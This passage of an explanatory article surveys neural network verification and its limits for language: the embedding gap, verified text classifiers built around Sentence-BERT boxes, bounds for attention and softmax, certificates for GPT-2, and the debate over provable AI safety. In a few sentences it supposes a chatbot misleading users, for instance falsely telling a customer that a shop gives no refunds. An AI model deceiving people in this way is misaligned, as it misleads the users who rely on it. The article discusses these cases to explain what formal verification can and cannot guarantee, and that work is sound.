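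This works because small changes to pixel values rarely change what an image shows. It stops working when the box gets large. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a box with ε = 0.5 around any photograph contains a uniformly grey image. A good classifier should not label that image as a stop sign, so the label borrowed from a photograph of one is wrong for part of the box.

Text has no comparable safe distance. "This drug is safe for children" and "This drug is not safe for children" differ by one word, so a person who judges one answer honest can't assume that the answers closest to it are honest too. Whether an answer deceives also depends on facts outside the text. "The shop is open" may be true at noon and false at midnight. Unless the network's input includes the time, the same input and output can be honest on one occasion and misleading on another, and no condition on inputs and outputs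 can distinguish the two cases.

One can still write down narrower properties, such as that a chatbot's reply to the exact question "Are you human?" must not begin with "Yes". This property is a formula over the scores the model gives to possible next words. But users can ask the question in thousands of ways, and a reply can mislead without the word "yes".

### The embedding gap

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, describe the problem in terms of a larger program that uses a network. An embedding function turns real objects into the list of numbers that the network takes as input, and another function turns its output back into something meaningful. A guarantee about the whole program then takes three proofs:

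1. The network satisfies a property stated over lists of numbers.
2. Any network with that property, together with the two conversion functions, satisfies a property stated over real objects.
3. Any component that satisfies the property over real objects makes the whole program behave as required.

Verifiers such as alpha-beta-CROWN prove properties only of vectors, but people want to make claims about the things those vectors represent. This mismatch is called the embedding gap.

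For ACAS Xu the gap is small. One property requires that the network not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The inputs are distances, angles and speeds, so apart from sensor errors, the embedding function does little more than rescale them. With a camera, the embedding function includes the lighting, the lens and the sensor, and the second proof would need a mathematical description of every scene that contains a stop sign.

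Even very simple data can make verification difficult. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of an input that is 0 for "yes" and 1 for "no". The exact constraint, "x = 0 or x = 1", splits the query into two cases, and 20 such inputs can produce about a million cases. Users therefore usually allow every value from 0 to 1. A proof over the whole interval is still valid for the two real answers, but the verifier may refute a property that holds for both of them. For example, a network that computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) outputs 0 for both "yes" and "no", so the property "the output is below 0.1" holds for every real answer. The verifier can still refute it with x = 0.5, which gives an output of 0.5 but is not a possible answer.

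The inputs a network will receive in use are called the data manifold, and they are usually a small part of the input space. Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should cover only those inputs, because there is no reason to demand particular behaviour elsewhere. The manifold usually has no precise definition, so people approximate it with small regions around the training examples.

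They propose better specification languages as a remedy. One such language, Vehicle, lets the user describe the embedding function in the specification and then generates the low-level queries automatically. This can prevent mistakes in translating a property, but someone still has to define the property.

### safeNLP: boxes around sentences

The safeNLP benchmark of small text classifiers is an attempt to verify something about language. It is partly a response to EU legislation that requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. One of its two datasets, R-U-A-Robot, contains such questions, and the other contains medical queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, its designers built each query as follows:

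1. Take a sentence from the positive class, such as "Are you a robot?"
2. Generate variants that should keep its meaning, by changing characters and words and by asking the language model Vicuna to rephrase it.
3. Use another model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every variant into a vector.
4. Find the smallest box in a 30-dimensional space that contains all these vectors.
5. Ask the verifier to prove that a small classifier assigns the positive class to every point in the box.

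The classifier has 30 inputs, 128 ReLUs, two outputs and 4,226 parameters. Its designers trained it on attacks inside boxes of this kind. With 20 seconds per query, alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck each decided all 1,080 queries, proving 418 and refuting 662.

A proof covers the variants that the designers generated and any other sentence whose vector lies in the box. It does not cover Sentence-BERT, which converts each sentence to a vector and has thousands of times as many parameters as the classifier. Sentence-BERT models normally output several hundred numbers, and the proof also leaves out the step needed to reduce these to 30.

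This limits the proof's usefulness. Anyone who already has a sentence can run the classifier on it. The proof adds something only for sentences that nobody has tried, and nobody knows whether those fall inside a proved box until a program has computed their vectors. One can estimate how often they do, but this takes ordinary testing on newly collected rephrasings.

A box may also contain a sentence with a different meaning. For example, the embedding of "Are you a fan of robots?" might be close to that of "Are you a robot?" If the first question lies inside a box proved for the second, the proof guarantees that the classifier gets the first question wrong.

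The 662 refutations are hard to interpret as well. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and no sentence may produce those numbers. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional box is in its corners. The largest ball that fits inside a 30-dimensional cube takes up about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of its volume, so if the real variants form a roughly round cloud, nearly all of the box around them is empty. A verifier searches the corners as thoroughly as the middle, so a refuted box doesn't show that a user could type something the classifier would miss.

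*NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) presents the method behind the benchmark and treats the embedding gap as something to measure and report alongside the share of proved boxes. Both measures matter because smaller boxes are easier to prove and contain fewer meaningless points, but are less likely to contain new rephrasings.

If every box were proved and every rephrasing fell inside one, the classifier would reliably recognise the question, and ordinary code could send a fixed reply such as "I am an AI system". That would guarantee disclosure, but the guarantee would not cover anything the chatbot says in its own words.

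### Letting a second network describe the region

Another way to narrow the gap is to train a network that generates realistic variations and verify it together with the network of interest. The Marabou team's VNN-COMP benchmark on distribution shifts does this for slanted handwriting. A generative network takes an image of a digit and a few numbers that control the slant, and passes the distorted image to a classifier. The input region is a small ball of slant settings around a typical value for that image. In 2026, six tools solved all 72 instances, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other 8.

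A second benchmark concerns a controller that uses camera images to steer a taxiing aircraft. A generative network produces each image from the aircraft's position across the taxiway, its heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The verifier has to prove that the controller's output stays close to the output of a simpler linear model. Nine tools solved all 60 instances, proving the property in 59 of them.

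These regions are more meaningful than a box of pixel changes, and only a few inputs vary. But the proofs hold only for images that the generator can produce. One has to compare these images with photographs to learn how well they match what a real camera records.

A developer could train a detector for deception on examples that people have labelled. A verifier could then in principle prove that no output of a chatbot triggers the detector. The proof would not rule out deceptive text that the detector misses.

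### Why attention is hard to bound

Even for properties that do have a formula, the networks behind language models are harder to bound than the ReLU networks of the previous sections. Language models are transformers, and the central operation of a transformer is attention. The model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a vector, and from it computes a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, it multiplies that token's query with the key of every token j, which gives a score sⱼ for each. It turns the scores into weights with the softmax function,

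aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ)),

and adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight.

A fully connected layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, whereas attention multiplies pairs of quantities that both depend on the input. It multiplies queries by keys, and then attention weights by values.

Zhouxing Shi and colleagues extended linear bounds to attention in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020). For a product x·y with x in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], they start from the fact that x − lₓ and y − l_y are never negative, and neither is their product. Multiplying out gives a linear lower bound:

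x·y ≥ l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·l_y.

Replacing y − l_y with u_y − y gives an upper bound in the same way:

x·y ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓ·u_y.

If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the bounds on xy at x = y = 0 are −1 and 1, although the product is 0. The error of the lower bound is (x − lₓ)(y − l_y), which can be as large as the product of the two interval widths. Doubling both widths quadruples the largest error, whereas the error for an unstable ReLU grows roughly in proportion to the width once the interval is large. Attention bounds can therefore be good on tiny regions and deteriorate quickly on larger ones.

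For softmax, the result depends heavily on how one writes the formula. Take two scores that each lie in [−1, 1]. With the formula above, interval analysis puts exp(s₁) between 0.37 and 2.72 and the sum between 0.74 and 5.44. The weight a₁ then lies between 0.07 and 3.69, even though a weight can never exceed 1. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(s₁) gives an equivalent formula:

a₁ = 1 / (1 + exp(s₂ − s₁)).

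The difference s₂ − s₁ lies in [−2, 2], so a₁ lies between 0.12 and 0.88, which is its exact range if the scores vary independently. If the scores depend on the same inputs, zonotopes and linear bounds can give an even tighter range. For example, if s₂ − s₁ is always −1, then a₁ is always 0.73.

DeepT, a zonotope verifier that Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues presented in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021), uses the second formula. Multiplying two zonotopes produces products of noise terms, as in

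(2 + e1)(3 + e2) = 6 + 3·e1 + 2·e2 + e1·e2.

The last term is not linear, so the verifier replaces it with a new noise term between −1 and 1. Hundreds of noise terms give tens of thousands of such products. DeepT has a fast version that bounds them all together and a slower one that examines them individually.

DeepT also uses the fact that the weights add up to 1. Suppose two tokens both have the value 10. Their weighted sum must be 10, but if each weight can independently be anything from 0.12 to 0.88, the bounds on the sum are 2.4 and 17.6. The constraint on the total removes this error. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) tracks the same dependence by expressing all the weights in shared noise terms. It presents this as the first sound treatment of softmax on whole sets of inputs, although DeepT had one five years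 earlier.

Bonaert and colleagues certified average radii up to 28 times as large as those certified by the linear method of Shi and colleagues. They also verified sentiment classifiers against synonym attacks, in which an attacker may replace every word with any synonym from a list. A sentence of 20 words with five options each has about 95 trillion versions, and one proof covers them all. Like a borrowed image label, a synonym list is a usable substitute for a definition of meaning. The guarantee depends on the quality of the list, because two words that are interchangeable in one sentence may not be in another.

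Zonotopes still fit softmax poorly. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*, Winninger, Urban and Wei (2025) describe a richer domain that adds linear constraints and two-valued noise terms, so it can represent non-convex sets. Computing bounds from such a set normally requires a mixed-integer solver, which takes exponential time and is impractical for large models. They replace the solver with an optimisation method based on Lagrangian duality, which is also the basis for beta-CROWN's multipliers.

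### From small vision transformers to GPT-2

The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed a vision transformer benchmark for VNN-COMP and simplified the networks so that verification tools might be able to handle them. One network has two layers and cuts each 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 image into 4 patches. The other has three layers and uses 16 patches. They have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters and correctly classify 59.78% and 62.21% of unaltered test images, respectively. Transformers normally use layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input. The team replaced it with batch normalisation, which is a fixed linear function after training.

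The property is local robustness at ε = 1/255, with 100 images per network and 100 seconds per image. In 2026, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 instances, NeuralSAT 63 and n2v 20. ACT reported proofs for all 200, but nobody has confirmed them. The designers had removed images that an attack could break and images that a simple linear bound could prove, so the provable share of attack-resistant images is higher than 123 out of 200. The result is still modest for networks this small. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has about 1,600 times as many parameters.

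*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a zonotope method to all 12 layers and 124 million parameters of that version of GPT-2. For 20 of 50 prompts, the method certified that the model's most likely next token stays the same at every point within a distance of 0.002 from the prompt's vectors.

These certificates are not proofs in the sense used so far. The method enlarges its error estimate by a safety factor, and the certificates must be tested for errors, which a sound verifier would not require. With a factor of 1.5, the method certified 54% of the prompts, but testing found that some certificates were false. Raising the factor to 2 removed these, leaving no known errors on 150 different texts from GPT-2 and a smaller model, each tested at three radii. Even if all 150 had received certificates, a true error rate of about 2% would be consistent with this result.

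A fully sound version would still guarantee very little about language. Replacing one token with another usually moves its vector much further than 0.002 in some coordinate, so most of these regions probably contain no other text. The certificate also covers only one next token. The model runs 100 times to write a 100-token reply, and each token it chooses becomes part of the next input. With GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token replies and about 10⁴⁸¹⁴ possible prompts that fill its 1,024-token limit.

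Other groups are also working at this scale. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies CORA's zonotopes to language models. In September 2026 Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, two of whom develop NeuralSAT, published *ZonoGPT*, whose subtitle calls it a step "towards" an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models. However precise such a domain is, the user still has to specify the input region and the output condition.

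### Proving average accuracy

A proof can give a lower bound on a model's average accuracy instead of covering every input individually. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) prove such bounds in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of K numbers, a task with an exact definition.

If there are 64 possible numbers and K is 4, there are about 16.8 million inputs. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but every increase of K by one multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof can use an understanding of how the model works. These models attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output, so the proof can bound how well a model performs each step, for all numbers at once, and combine the bounds.

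Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model, and the bounds were tighter when that understanding was more faithful to the model. The main obstacle was that a trained model's weights deviate slightly from the clean mechanism, with no obvious structure. A short proof has to assume that all these deviations combine in the worst possible way, so the bound gets looser with every step, as in interval analysis.

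An average also requires a distribution over inputs. Here every sequence of numbers is equally likely, so one can count the sequences that the model handles correctly. For a chatbot, nobody has a formula for how likely each possible message is, or for the correct reply. Even a high average would allow failures on a few inputs, and an attacker may choose those inputs.

### The debate about provable AI safety

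Some researchers want to base AI safety in general on proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a framework with three parts: a world model that describes how an AI system's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification that states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

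This approach directly addresses the embedding gap, because the specification refers to events in the modelled world and not to pixels or tokens. A requirement such as "the reactor stays below this temperature" is easy to state once there is a model of the reactor. The approach also allows people to verify a plan or a small controller designed by a large AI system without verifying the system itself. However, the guarantee depends on the world model. If the model omits a way for the reactor to overheat, the reactor can still overheat even though the proof is valid.

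Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023) for deploying verified code in place of networks. A network would first learn a task. An AI system would then extract what the network had learned, write it as an ordinary program and prove that the program meets its specification. People could check the proof and use the program without trusting the AI that wrote it.

There is some evidence that the extraction step can work. Eric Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues reported in 2024 that an automatic method turned small recurrent networks into Python programs for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. But these were tasks such as adding numbers, which a person could have programmed directly. If someone extracted a program that recognises cats, there would still be no formal definition of a cat to verify it against.

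In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world, and that the most serious AI risks involve systems, such as human bodies and societies, that nobody can model precisely enough for a strong guarantee. For example, the designers of a DNA synthesiser could prove that it refuses every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But to prove that it never makes anything dangerous, they would need to know what every other sequence does in a human body.

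The two sides disagree less about mathematics than about how much of the risk a precise specification can capture, so faster verifiers would not settle the disagreement. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) expects that verifying individual properties will become feasible even for models with billions of parameters. It also states that nobody has an adequate mathematical model of how changes to a text affect its meaning, and that most defences for language models, including training on human feedback, have no provable guarantees.

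Where a precise specification does exist, verifying the network is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose a shop's chatbot can issue refunds, and no refund may exceed $100. A few lines of ordinary code between the chatbot and the payment system can block larger ones, and a proof about that code holds whatever the network does. In the scheme of Cordeiro and colleagues, the third proof then succeeds for every possible component, so the first two are unnecessary. However, the code cannot stop the chatbot from falsely telling a customer that the shop gives no refunds.
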